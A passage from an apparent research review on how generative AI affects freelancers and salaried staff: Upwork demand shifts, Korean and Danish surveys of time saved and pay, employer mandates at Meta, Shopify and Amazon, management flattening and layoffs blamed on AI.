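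For each of the 63 categories, Chin and colleagues divided its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. The results fit simple substitution in 43 categories, where work that people often do with ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and other work gained. Of the remaining 20, 14 lost share although people seldom use ChatGPT for them. Web design, for example, makes up only 0.15% of ChatGPT conversations but lost an eighth of its Upwork share in a year. Clients may be using specialised design software with AI built in, which ChatGPT records would miss.

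Automation reached translators before the other occupations. Hui and colleagues cite research by Yilmaz and co-authors, who found that Google's machine translation had already reduced translators' employment. Siddiq and Zhang rate translation as the most exposed category on Upwork, with language models able to halve the time needed for 80% of its tasks. Cheaper translation also created business, though mostly for people other than translators. In research that Brookings describes, machine translation on the shopping site eBay significantly increased trade between countries. Sellers gain when they reach foreign buyers this way, while translators are unaffected if nobody would have hired them for those listings.

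The effect on illustrators and designers seems to depend on the kind of work. Teutloff and colleagues cite a study by Lysyakov and Viswanathan, which found that after image generators arrived, weaker designers left a design platform and stronger ones moved to more complex projects. This fits the table above, where illustration lost share but graphic design, which includes layouts and presentations for a particular client, hardly did. Chin and colleagues cite similar research on Upwork, where exposed freelancers bid for more valuable contracts outside their old field, but specialised knowledge limited how far they could move.

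Buyers are commissioning more AI-made work. Upwork's *Future Workforce Index 2026* reports that contracts for creative production with generative AI grew by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total spending rose by about 65%. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* reports a 329% rise in demand for AI video generation and editing. These figures don't show how many clients would otherwise have paid an illustrator or a film crew, so the growth could reflect new demand, displaced human work or both. The fall in earnings per contract suggests that people who only operate the generator are easy to replace.

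### Working with AI and cleaning up after it

Upwork says that freelancers doing AI work earn 34% more per hour than others. Chin and colleagues found a smaller premium in clients' posted hourly rates, which are 9% higher for AI-related jobs. Within the same category and month, posted rates are only about 1.5% higher, but fixed budgets are 52% higher. Freelancers hired for AI-related jobs also work 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Part of the 34% may reflect experience rather than AI work itself. In Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), Upwork's Kelly Monahan said that the extra earnings typically go to people who already had experience in their field.

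The larger jobs often combine tasks that clients used to buy separately, such as generating a video, editing it and adding motion graphics. In AI-related jobs, 8.4% of task pairs were rare before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other jobs. This resembles Garicano's argument about bundles, because a freelancer who delivers the finished video is harder to replace with software than one who supplies a single step.

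A freelancer who uses AI can gain from it and lose work to it at the same time. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh who use generative AI, points out that earlier research saw workers as either losing demand or gaining output. These freelancers look for work from clients in wealthier countries, and there are far fewer jobs than people who want them, so part of what they gain in speed may go to clients as lower prices. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that falling prices leave freelancers no time to learn a skill deeply, so they give up on learning, depend more on AI and spend their time checking its output, which further reduces the market value of their own skill. No employer has a reason to break this cycle by paying for their training.

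Some clients pay people to check or repair what AI has made. Upwork (2025) reported growing demand for fact-checking and video editing in August 2025, and managers in the data that Axios describes trusted people, with or without AI, more than AI alone. There is little evidence of how much of this work exists. Chin and colleagues count posts for improving AI output as AI-related, but combine them with posts for building chatbots and producing AI video. Even if a large part of Upwork's $112 million were repair work, it would be a few per cent of what clients spend there. Job posts also don't always identify repair work, because a client who wants AI text proofread need not mention that a machine wrote it. A real return to human work would bring a recovery in writing posts, but their share was still falling in the first half of 2026.

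### How far this applies to salaried staff

Freelance platforms show which tasks clients will give to AI when nothing prevents them, but the same technology can affect employees much less. Merola and colleagues warn that platforms are an unusually flexible part of the labour market, and contrast them with the Danish registers, which show no such losses among employees. Hui and colleagues could not tell whether freelancers who lost jobs on Upwork found work elsewhere.

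Freelance platforms include few journalists or game artists, most of whom work for publishers and studios. When one of these employers cuts jobs, falling advertising income or a cancelled game can explain the cuts as well as AI can. Outsiders can't test these explanations by comparing the affected jobs with an unaffected category on the same platform, as they can with freelance work.

Freelancers may also be losing work to salaried employees who now do more themselves. Chin and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, among the work messages to ChatGPT that it could tie to a particular occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. When a marketing manager writes her own product descriptions with ChatGPT, a freelance copywriter loses a client and the manager takes on extra work, possibly for the same salary. Ranganathan and Ye observed employees widening their duties in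 a similar way.

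## Surveys: who gets the time saved and what workers expect

To find out who benefits when AI saves time at work, researchers have asked employees how much time they save and what they do with it. In Denmark, researchers have also matched the answers to official records of pay and hours.

### How much time AI saves

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Of these, 51.8% had used generative AI for their job, and 37.4% had done so in the past week. Respondents listed their main tasks and reported how many hours AI had added to or taken off each one, rather than giving one overall estimate of the time saved. Among those who had used AI in the past week, working time fell by 3.8% on average. About half saved little or no time, while a small group saved more than 20%.

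On average, a single task accounted for about 70% of the time a user saved. The share was 84% for professionals in culture, the arts and sport and 45% for sales and customer service managers, but these groups had only 43 and 20 people.

AI users in the United States save 5.4% of their weekly hours, according to a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming that Merola and colleagues summarise. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, cites a figure of 26% for the share of American workers using AI in late 2024.

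In the largest of these surveys, reported in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), Denmark's national statistics office invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI to take part, and about 25,000 answered in late 2024. People who had ever used a chatbot for work saved an average of 3.0% of their working hours. Marketing professionals saved 6.1%, human resources staff 3.5%, journalists 2.5% and teachers 0.7%.

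| | Who counts as a user | Time saved by users | Time saved across all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Used AI for work in the past week (37.4%) | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| United States | Used AI on the job (26%) | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Denmark, 11 exposed occupations | Ever used a chatbot for work (about 60%) | 3.0% | About 1.8% |

The last column is roughly the product of the two before it. The Danish figure is higher only because the survey left out occupations less exposed to AI.

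Some people in exposed jobs save no time with AI because they don't use it. Henseke used interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. Among people in similarly exposed occupations, graduates and people with more say in their organisation's decisions were more likely to use AI. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use it than women in the same occupation.

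### Where the hour goes

Suh and Oh tested whether workers turned saved time into extra work by asking them to rate their current output, taking their output before using AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and the change in output was 0.008, practically zero. Merola and colleagues conclude that workers save time but do not, on average, produce more.

That does not follow from the correlation alone. Suppose two analysts each save 10% of their time and write as many reports as before, while two others work the same hours as before and write 10% more. Time saved and extra output are then perfectly negatively correlated, yet the team's output has risen by 5%. The Korean result does show that people who saved more time did not produce more than others. Over a third of users reported that their output had fallen, and 40% of those said they were not yet used to the tools.

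Part of the saved time becomes leisure at work. Suh and Oh asked separately for total hours at work and for hours actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. Among users, AI raised the share of time at work spent on leisure by 1.3 percentage points. For someone who is at work for 40 hours a week and active for 36 of them, that is about 31 minutes a week, while a saving of 3.8% of active time is about 82 minutes. Roughly 23 minutes of each hour saved would therefore become leisure. That is well under half, although Suh and Oh describe leisure as the main way workers benefit.

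Danish workers gave a different account. Of the chatbot users who saved time, 85% said they spent it on other tasks, 29% on more of the same task, 7% on breaks and 6% on leisure. They could choose several answers, and the percentages are shares of people, not of time saved. Unlike the Koreans, they also had to say outright that they used the time to rest. The Korean method is therefore probably better at detecting leisure, and the Danish one at showing that most people also take on other work.

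Employers often cannot see the time saved. Merola and colleagues note that small and medium-sized companies in particular lack the performance measures they would need to reassign that time. One worker's time saving may also create work for a colleague. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, studied product managers at Microsoft, who decide what a software product should do and coordinate the people who build it. One described putting a lot of work into improving contributions that colleagues had plainly generated with AI and not revised. The national surveys do not subtract this kind of extra work from the time saved.

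### How much of it reaches pay

Danish chatbot users earn about 9% more than comparable non-users if their employer encourages chatbots and 4% more if it does not, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences to compare how the pay of users and non-users changed after November 2022. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years later and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for those who saved more than an hour on each day of use. It was also the same for teachers, whose pay mostly follows central agreements, and for software developers, who negotiate theirs locally or individually.

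A limit of 2% is less strict than it sounds. If users save 3% of their time, pay could have risen by half that much without showing up clearly in the records. (In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) had put the limit at 1%.) The survey answers narrow the range, because 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings at all. Counting those who did report a change, the average perceived effect was a rise of 0.19% where the employer encouraged chatbots and 0.05% where it did not. If an hour saved is worth an hour's pay, then

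share of the gain that reaches pay = change in pay / share of working time saved

This gives 0.19 / 3.0, or about 6%, when employers encourage chatbot use and 0.05 / 3.0, or about 2%, when they don't. For each hour saved, the employee would receive about four minutes' pay in the first case and about one minute's pay in the second. The 6% is probably a little too high, because the 3.0% is an average for all users, and those whose employers encourage chatbots report larger time savings.

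Humlum and Vestergaard find the result surprising for people who learned to use chatbots without their employer's help. In a competitive labour market, these workers could take the skill to another firm, so their current employer should have to pay for it. One explanation they offer is that employees value the tool as a perk and accept the same pay for easier or more interesting work. Another explanation, based on the bargaining formula, is that a chatbot anyone can use may improve the employer's alternatives as much as it improves the employee's work. The Danish data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

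Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release. This was the main reason that, by December 2024, the time they worked in their current occupation had grown by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. But people often change jobs to earn more, with or without AI, and someone new to an occupation has more reason to ask a chatbot for help. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that chatbot use could lead to switching, or switching to chatbot use.

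### New tasks for the same pay

Among Danish chatbot users whose employers did nothing to support AI use, about 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI. The share was about 17% where employers encouraged chatbots, provided one or offered training. Staff who received training were especially likely to report new tasks. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved generating content, such as drafts and ideas. Another 35% involved checking AI output or ensuring its use met legal and ethical rules, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into the organisation's work.

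Workers who had taken on such tasks saw no change in their earnings either. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. This is a clear case of jobs changing under the same contract. Chatbots may not be the only cause, though, since employers that were already reorganising may also have been the ones that bought chatbots and ran training courses.

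Henseke tried to separate the effect of AI from that kind of change. In the European survey, AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than comparable non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say that it had created new ones. But the question concerned technology in general, and people in fast-changing jobs may be quicker to try AI. Henseke therefore grouped workers by occupation and country, and predicted each group's AI use only from the occupation's exposure to AI and how common AI is elsewhere in that country. A group's own enthusiasm for change should have little effect on this prediction.

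With this method, Henseke found no statistically detectable effect of AI on either lost or new tasks. The estimate for new tasks was that for every 100 additional AI users, about 10 more people would have new tasks, with a margin of error from roughly 22 fewer to 42 more. The Danish figures of 8% and 17% fall well inside that range, so the European result is too imprecise to contradict or confirm the Danish workers' own accounts.

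### What executives and employees expect

Yotzov and co-authors, in a study described by Merola and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

In the Danish records, total hours changed about as much at workplaces that encouraged chatbots as at others, with effects above 2% ruled out. The share of staff aged 22 to 25 also changed similarly. Employment of young people has fallen in several AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, as it has in the United States. Their share of employment fell by 0.6 percentage points, but Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that encouraged chatbot use could account for at most 0.14 points of that.

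This is stronger evidence on actual use than American studies that infer adoption from job advertisements. But even where employers did nothing to support chatbots, about 41% of workers had used one, so the study compares more use with less, rather than use with no use. A firm that stopped hiring juniors because it expected AI to replace them later could also appear in either group.

The executives in Yotzov and co-authors' survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees surveyed at the same time expected employment to rise by 0.5%. If productivity means output per worker, the executives' forecasts imply that output will grow by about 0.7% (1.014 × 0.993 = 1.007), so about half of the productivity gain would go to extra output and half to lower staffing.

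Both forecast changes are small, and a company could lose 0.7% of its jobs over three years without dismissing anyone. The executives also seldom used the tool whose effects they were predicting. They averaged about 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. But they decide on hiring, so their forecast is partly a plan. Employees who expect growth have less reason to ask for protection before that plan takes effect.

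### The tasks people want to keep

An employee may save time with AI and still spend less of her week on the work she enjoys. Suppose a copywriter works 40 hours a week, 20 on headlines and concepts, which she enjoys, and 20 on adapting texts to other formats, which she doesn't. If AI saves her four hours of adapting and she spends them on concepts, the enjoyable share of her week rises from 50% to 60%. If it saves her four hours of writing headlines and she spends them checking AI copy, the share falls to 40%. Surveys would record a 10% time saving in both cases.

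Suh and Oh asked people which of their tasks gave them fulfilment or a sense of achievement. The share of time spent on such tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. They also asked how AI had changed people's job satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to 5. Workers who had saved 10% of their time scored about 0.4 points higher than similar workers who had saved none, while a 10% increase in output was associated with a score only 0.07 points higher. People seem to enjoy the time they save, even when they produce nothing extra. But people who like AI may also overestimate how much time it saves them.

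In the Microsoft study, Ulloa and colleagues surveyed 885 product managers between April and June 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Most did not hesitate to give AI chores such as formatting and summarising meetings, but they kept tasks that they saw as part of who they were or for which others would hold them responsible. One manager, who was proud of writing well, said of AI-written text, "It's not my craft anymore." Another, a former journalist, would not let AI dilute their personal voice.

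These results don't provide a list of tasks to protect from AI, because 73% of respondents without staff used it to draft or refine documents. The same task can be a chore to one person and a craft to another, so an instruction to start every draft with AI will please some staff and offend others. Accountability depends less on personal preference. One manager who had delegated a newsletter to AI pointed out that it still appeared under the manager's own name, so any mistakes would damage the manager's reputation.

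Among product managers who did not manage staff, 81% agreed that AI often saved them time, but 56% said their work took no less effort. Some also resented pressure from above to use it. One said that staff had "no choice but to use GenAI", without any discussion of its effects on creativity, and another feared becoming "a data entry monkey" in a company with no mid-level jobs left to move up into. These comments concern discretion and career prospects, both of which professionals typically believe their employer owes them.

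### Broken promises, trust and leaving

A survey that measured the psychological contract directly would ask employees what they believe their employer owes them and whether it has delivered. A breach is an employee's belief that the employer has failed to deliver what it owes. None of the studies in this section reports on breach, trust in the employer or intention to leave, so the evidence linking AI to broken promises is indirect.

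The Danish records don't measure how employees felt, but they do show whether employees left. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had no unusual change in the rate at which people left, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out changes larger than 0.5% of staff a month. A change of that size would add up to about 6% of staff over a year, so they could have missed a moderate rise in resignations. Disappointed employees may also stay and put in less effort, especially when few other firms are hiring.

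Ulloa and colleagues also found that 68% of people managers at Microsoft said they encouraged their staff to use AI, but only 47% of the other product managers said their own manager had encouraged them. The two groups were not matched, so some of the gap may come from who answered. Still, if employees don't notice encouragement that managers believe they give, the two sides could easily disagree about something as vague as a promise of training.

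To test for a breach properly, researchers would have to survey the same employees before and after their employer introduced AI, and compare them with people whose employer had not. In Denmark, where surveys can be linked to employment records, they could then see whether those who felt let down left their jobs.

### How reliable the answers are

All three estimates of time saved depend on what people say about themselves. The Danish respondents chose among broad ranges of minutes, which Humlum and Vestergaard converted into a share of an eight-hour day:

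time saved = minutes saved per day of use / (480 × working days between uses)

A daily user who chose the range from 15 to 60 minutes was counted as saving 37.5 minutes, or 7.8% of working time. The true figure could be anywhere from 3.1% to 12.5%. Such errors partly cancel out across thousands of people, but not if most people overestimate. Merola and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and co-authors in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work with AI tools from early 2025. But the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, which relied on software logs, found that users spent about two hours less on email each week, or 5% of a 40-hour week.

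People may also misreport how much they use AI. Those who expect others to think less of them for using it have a reason to understate their use, and one Microsoft product manager felt discouraged by "anti-AI" teammates. People who want to look relevant have a reason to overstate it, and another product manager described colleagues who publicised trivial AI projects for that purpose. Ulloa and colleagues compared people's answers with their logged use and found a rank correlation of only 0.37, where 1 would mean that both put people in the same order. Part of the mismatch arose because the logs covered only Microsoft 365 Copilot, while the question covered every generative AI tool.

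AI enthusiasts may also be more likely to answer. About 22% of the invited Danes responded, as did 17% of the Microsoft product managers. Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the incentive for taking part and found that their results did not depend on how willing people were to respond. They also checked the sample against official records of age, earnings and wealth. The Korean researchers recruited from an online panel and weighted the answers to match the workforce by age, gender and occupation, but this cannot correct for panel members being more comfortable with computers than others of the same age and occupation.

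Question wording can change the results even more. Henseke's European survey, which asked about tools such as ChatGPT in face-to-face interviews, found that 12% of workers used AI in 2024. A telephone survey of workers in the European Union found 30% when it asked about use of "AI-powered tools" over the previous year. Estimates of time saved will differ just as much if one survey counts people who tried a chatbot once and another counts only those who used one in the last week.

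These figures are also going out of date quickly. According to Henseke, the share of American workers using generative AI on the job rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. Over the same period, agents that carry out whole tasks came into wider use alongside chatbots. The time saved has probably grown since these surveys, but employees' share of it may not have.

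## What employers have announced and now require

In 2025, some employers began to put in writing what they expect of staff who have access to AI, usually in a memo from the chief executive or the head of human resources. The memo does not change the employment contract, but it does change how staff are expected to work, what counts in their appraisals and when a team may hire. Employees do not sign it, so those who object can complain or pretend to comply, and some have done each. The best-documented cases come from technology companies, which adopt AI early and attract reporters, so they are better evidence of what employers can do than of what is typical.

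### Making AI use compulsory

In mid-November 2025 Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, told staff that their "AI-driven impact" would count in performance reviews from 2026 (HR Grapevine, *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026*, 2025). The policy was in force by February 2026 (eWeek, *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*, 2026). Meta also introduced a review system called Checkpoint, which sorts employees into four groups, ties bonuses to those groups and gives more weight to output than to effort (Fortune, 2026). Employees who work well without AI now have a reason to use it anyway, or at least to emphasize any use they make of it.

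A large Chinese medical-device company set a stricter rule. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies it using the text and time of every query that about 5,000 employees sent to the company's internal AI assistant. The company opened the assistant to its sales, research, support and administrative staff in March 2025, and after a month only 14.8% had tried it. The chief executive's office then ordered all of them to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it again.

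The order got more people to try the assistant. Another 31.2% used it for the first time in April and 9.1% in May, bringing the total to about 55%. But 12% of active users sent exactly 200 queries, 95% sent no more than 220, and activity rose sharply toward the end of the month. About 31% of the queries repeated an earlier one or were unrelated to work.

Branches reported that staff found the target too time-consuming, and in July headquarters cut it to 100 without looking at what people had been asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches waited for written instructions. Nineteen branches switched at once, while 15 still enforced the old target in December. Gong and colleagues used this uneven rollout to compare branches with different targets in the same month. The lower target reduced usage by 29 queries per person a month, or 30%, and about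 nine tenths of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the 500-plus sales employees in the data, the only group whose individual results the researchers could see.

The branches that switched first were not chosen at random, and a branch that passes on good news quickly may be better run in other ways. But sales had moved in parallel before the change, which makes better management less likely to explain the gain. The comparison is between two targets, so it cannot show whether the company would have done better with no target.

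An internal leaderboard at Amazon ranked engineers by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Some engineers set AI agents to do unnecessary tasks to move up, a practice called "tokenmaxxing" after tokens, the units of text in which AI use is counted. Amazon shut the leaderboard down and said it had never been an approved tool, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026). The company still wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

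Senior engineers at Amazon called counts of tokens, tool use and code changes "deeply flawed" in a memo to the company's engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) made public on 27 October in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They still defended using the counts with care, because the counts had so far correlated well with the results that matter. That correlation may arise because strong teams both take up AI sooner and deliver more, and the Chinese company's sales staff sold more after their employer asked for fewer queries. The memo treats the counts as relevant to careers but, as Human Resources Director points out, leaves open whether they affect formal reviews or promotion. It asks engineers who find that AI does not help with their work to document the reasons and raise them with their manager, and Amazon's leaders want to treat this as a finding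 rather than a failure.

Other employers are also reconsidering whether to reward staff simply for using AI, mainly because of the cost, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026). The Chinese company lowered its target because staff complained. Amazon had a financial reason to change course because it was paying for the wasted computing.

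### Asking for proof before hiring

In late March 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told staff that teams had to show why they could not get work done with AI before asking for more people or money. He added that using AI effectively was now "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify" (Fortune, 2025). Lütke published the memo himself, explaining at the top that someone was already leaking it.

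The rule shifts the burden of proof to the team that wants a new post, which must show that AI cannot do the work. Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI* objects that "you can't prove a negative." A team can show that a model failed at a task today, but not that a better prompt or next month's model would also fail. A manager who wants the new post and also runs the test has little reason to try hard to make the AI succeed.

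A team can also be refused a new post under this rule even if AI could never do the job. Suppose three copywriters each spend 20 hours a week drafting, and their team asks for a fourth. AI cannot question the client or argue for a concept, but if it did all the drafting, it would free 60 hours a week, more than the 40 a new copywriter would add. If the copywriters spent half of that time briefing the AI and checking its copy, it would free only 30 hours, and the team would still need help. The decision therefore depends heavily on how honestly the team counts this time.

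Meta planned to combine layoffs with closing open positions in 2026, according to documents that Reuters describes in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Limits on hiring fit Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that companies that adopted generative AI reduced their junior staff by hiring less. They also affect current employees, because a designer who expected a new colleague to take over some of her work has to keep doing it herself.

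### Fewer managers and larger teams

*AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was removing management layers and raising the ratio of other staff to managers. Jassy had argued that middle managers can hinder speed and ownership. That month Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, said he intended to cut 500 of its 4,100 jobs.

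Amazon has also tested replacing job titles at its Ring and Blink home-security units. White-collar staff in charge of products become "builders" and their bosses become "builder leads", according to Reuters' *AI Turns Engineers and Project Managers into 'Builders'*. The change costs Amazon almost nothing, but losing the title may make it harder for a product manager to find a similar job elsewhere.

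Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut about 20% of its staff in 2026 while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that most of those who left were "measurers" (quoted by the journalist Sharon Goldman in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, 2026). The term covers finance, legal and internal audit staff as well as middle managers, so how many managers lost their jobs is unclear from his statement. He also said that Cloudflare had a record number of vacancies in areas that drive growth, so the company was at least partly changing the kinds of people it employs.

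Meta had the most drastic plan but dropped much of it. At a retreat in January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives planned an "AI native" company in which small groups of people would oversee AI agents. Two people familiar with the plan told Reuters that the executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. The plan included layoffs in May and November. Meta laid off 10% of its employees on 20 May but called off planning for the November round. By then staff were in open revolt, and internal data suggested that the agents were not delivering the productivity gains Meta had hoped for. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) links the cancellation to the agents' performance, although either problem alone could have led Meta to cancel.

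Even after the company called off the cuts, morale was low and the culture had turned mercenary, according to Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. The theory of relational contracts would predict something like this, because employees who learn that their company considered cutting their jobs have less reason to count on future rewards, even if they stay.

Meta's new applied AI engineering division has 50 employees for each manager, according to *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A manager who spent an entire 40-hour week on those employees would have 48 minutes for each. With 12 direct reports, which Lichtenberg gives as the American average, the manager would have 3 hours and 20 minutes for each.

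The average span has nearly doubled since 2013, so at least some of the increase may predate generative AI. A few very large teams can also raise the average. If nine managers have six people each and a tenth has 66, the average span is 12, although nine of the ten teams are half that size.

Some reorganisations have made teams smaller. Rob Levin of the consulting firm McKinsey told Nolan about a healthcare company that replaced a ten-person software team with units of three, and said that two or three people could manage 50 to 100 AI agents. Nick South of Boston Consulting Group expects companies to need more people in coordinating roles, because someone has to check that the agents do what they should. Both firms sell advice on such changes, but South's forecast is close to Xu and colleagues' model, in which AI at first raises a firm's ratio of managers to other staff.

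### Gartner's forecast for 2026

In 2024 the research firm Gartner forecast that by 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to remove more than half of their middle-management posts. Lichtenberg describes the forecast more loosely, as one in five businesses planning to use AI to streamline their layers. A company that removes one management layer out of six would fit Lichtenberg's description but not Gartner's forecast.

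The most cited figure in this debate comes from a survey of 15,000 professionals worldwide by the consulting firm Korn Ferry. About 41% said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year, Sharon Goldman reports. The percentage is of employees, not companies, so large employers have more weight. Respondents could also say yes because one division had lost one layer, whether or not AI was the reason.

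The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders internationally, and the results came out in October 2026. According to *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026), 38% expected fewer middle managers as their organisations adopted AI, and 36% expected fewer frontline managers and project leaders. These were still expectations, with two months left in Gartner's forecast period. Only 4% expected cuts among top executives. Eva Selenko, a professor of work psychology at Loughborough Business School, had told Nolan a year earlier that people at the top will not give up power even if AI could do part of their jobs.

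Gartner's original forecast was probably wrong by a wide margin, though none of these surveys measured how many posts had gone. If a fifth of organisations, of average size, had each removed half of their middle managers, a tenth of all middle-management posts would be gone. The job-advertisement studies found only that exposed firms advertised fewer managerial posts relative to others. Sharon Goldman reports that flattening is still far from mainstream and that the biggest changes are at technology-minded companies.

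### Using employees' work to direct AI

*Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes what it calls the cafeteria problem, in which someone developing a product or document often has to consult experts in several fields and combine their advice. Some of the more than twenty companies in the study have used generative AI to predict what those experts would say, based on the experts' past work. The Chinese medical-device company did something similar when it trained its assistant on technical documents, customer records and regulatory archives.

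Employers may be able to do this without asking, because they often own what their staff write at work. But the experts wrote those documents to inform colleagues, and few probably expected them to be used to answer questions in their place. If AI can give a passable version of an expert's advice, the employer also has a better fallback in a pay negotiation. The expert may get fewer requests for help, and so fewer chances to show managers what she knows. However, contact between colleagues increased at the European technology services firm that gave staff an assistant built on company knowledge.

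When AI relies on employees' notes, someone also has to keep those notes up to date. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon, after a series of outages at its online shop, traced one incident to an engineer who had followed bad advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal wiki. Experts who suspect that their notes will help to replace them have little reason to correct those notes.

Employees also leave a record each time they use AI. Gong and colleagues linked every query to the sender's job and branch, and had a language model judge how relevant it was to that person's work. They did this for research, but an employer with the same logs could do it for appraisals. Staff who ask the assistant about things they are embarrassed not to know could then have those questions held against them.

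### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That averages about 5,000 a month, but only 1,200 came in October (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). The count covers announced cuts (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*), and companies may make more or fewer cuts than they announce.

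There is good reason to think that employers sometimes use AI as an excuse for layoffs. Blaming AI lets a chief executive sound modern and avoid admitting to weak sales or earlier over-hiring. Wilkins considers it premature to attribute the layoffs to automation alone, because evidence of productivity gains is scarce, and cites a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak in which AI users worked 90 minutes a day more than non-users. That figure is weak evidence, because people with heavier workloads may be more likely to use AI. Meta is a stronger example, since it laid off a tenth of its staff when its own data suggested that the agents were disappointing. Most of the executives Yotzov and co-authors surveyed also reported that AI had no effect on employment.

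But companies can also cut jobs because of AI in ways that would never appear in Goldman Sachs's count. Shopify's rule stops a post from being created, so there is nobody to lay off. Meta's plan included closing vacancies and pushing out people it considered poor performers, and most of its details were secret until Reuters saw the documents. A company whose staff have revolted also has a reason to give a different explanation next time. Reporting on Amazon's outages suggests that official accounts of AI's role can change between drafts. Fortune cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting. Amazon disputes the newspaper's account and says that only one incident involved AI tools.

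The timing of layoffs may also hide AI's part in them. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, most will presumably blame the downturn. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in November the bank expected companies to keep hiring and firing few people for another year. Sceptics quoted in that article doubt that a wave of AI layoffs is coming, because bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output.

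Both kinds of error can occur at once, and they can cancel out:

layoffs blamed on AI = (AI layoffs × share that companies admit) + (other layoffs × share that companies wrongly blame on AI)

Suppose companies lay off 100,000 people, 10,000 of them because of AI. If they admit half of the AI layoffs and wrongly blame AI for 5% of the others, they will attribute 5,000 + 4,500 = 9,500 layoffs to AI. That is close to the true 10,000, but almost half of those 9,500 people lost their jobs for other reasons. So a plausible total does not mean that any particular company's explanation is true.

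Goldman Sachs economists also estimated in the spring of 2026 that AI had raised US unemployment by 0.1 percentage points, according to Lichtenberg. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, that is about 170,000 people. This figure is not directly comparable with the 208,000, because many people who lost their jobs have since found others, and graduates whom nobody hired can be unemployed without having been laid off.

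### Redesigning work with the people who do it

The MIT researchers interviewed staff or held workshops at more than fifty companies over three years, according to the executive summary of *Humans in the Loop*. Some companies had applied AI to tasks that employees enjoy and that make them feel valuable, which led to resistance. The researchers recommend starting with the bottlenecks that workers and employers would both be glad to lose. Companies need to ask employees which tasks those are, since Ulloa and colleagues found that product managers disagreed about which tasks were chores. Employees are more likely to use AI willingly if a company first applies it to the work they complain about rather than the work that is easiest to automate.

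Employees in the MIT study often had considerable discretion over how they used the tools, and companies differed widely in how they used the same technology. As AI spread, professional and technical staff increasingly oversaw a process instead of carrying it out. Oversight jobs can be good or bad. Nuclear power plant operators supervise automated systems and are usually well paid for interesting, intense work, while factory workers who monitor machines often earn less. A copywriter who investigates why a campaign's AI copy keeps going wrong has a more skilled job than one who approves 300 product descriptions a day, and the employer decides which job to create.

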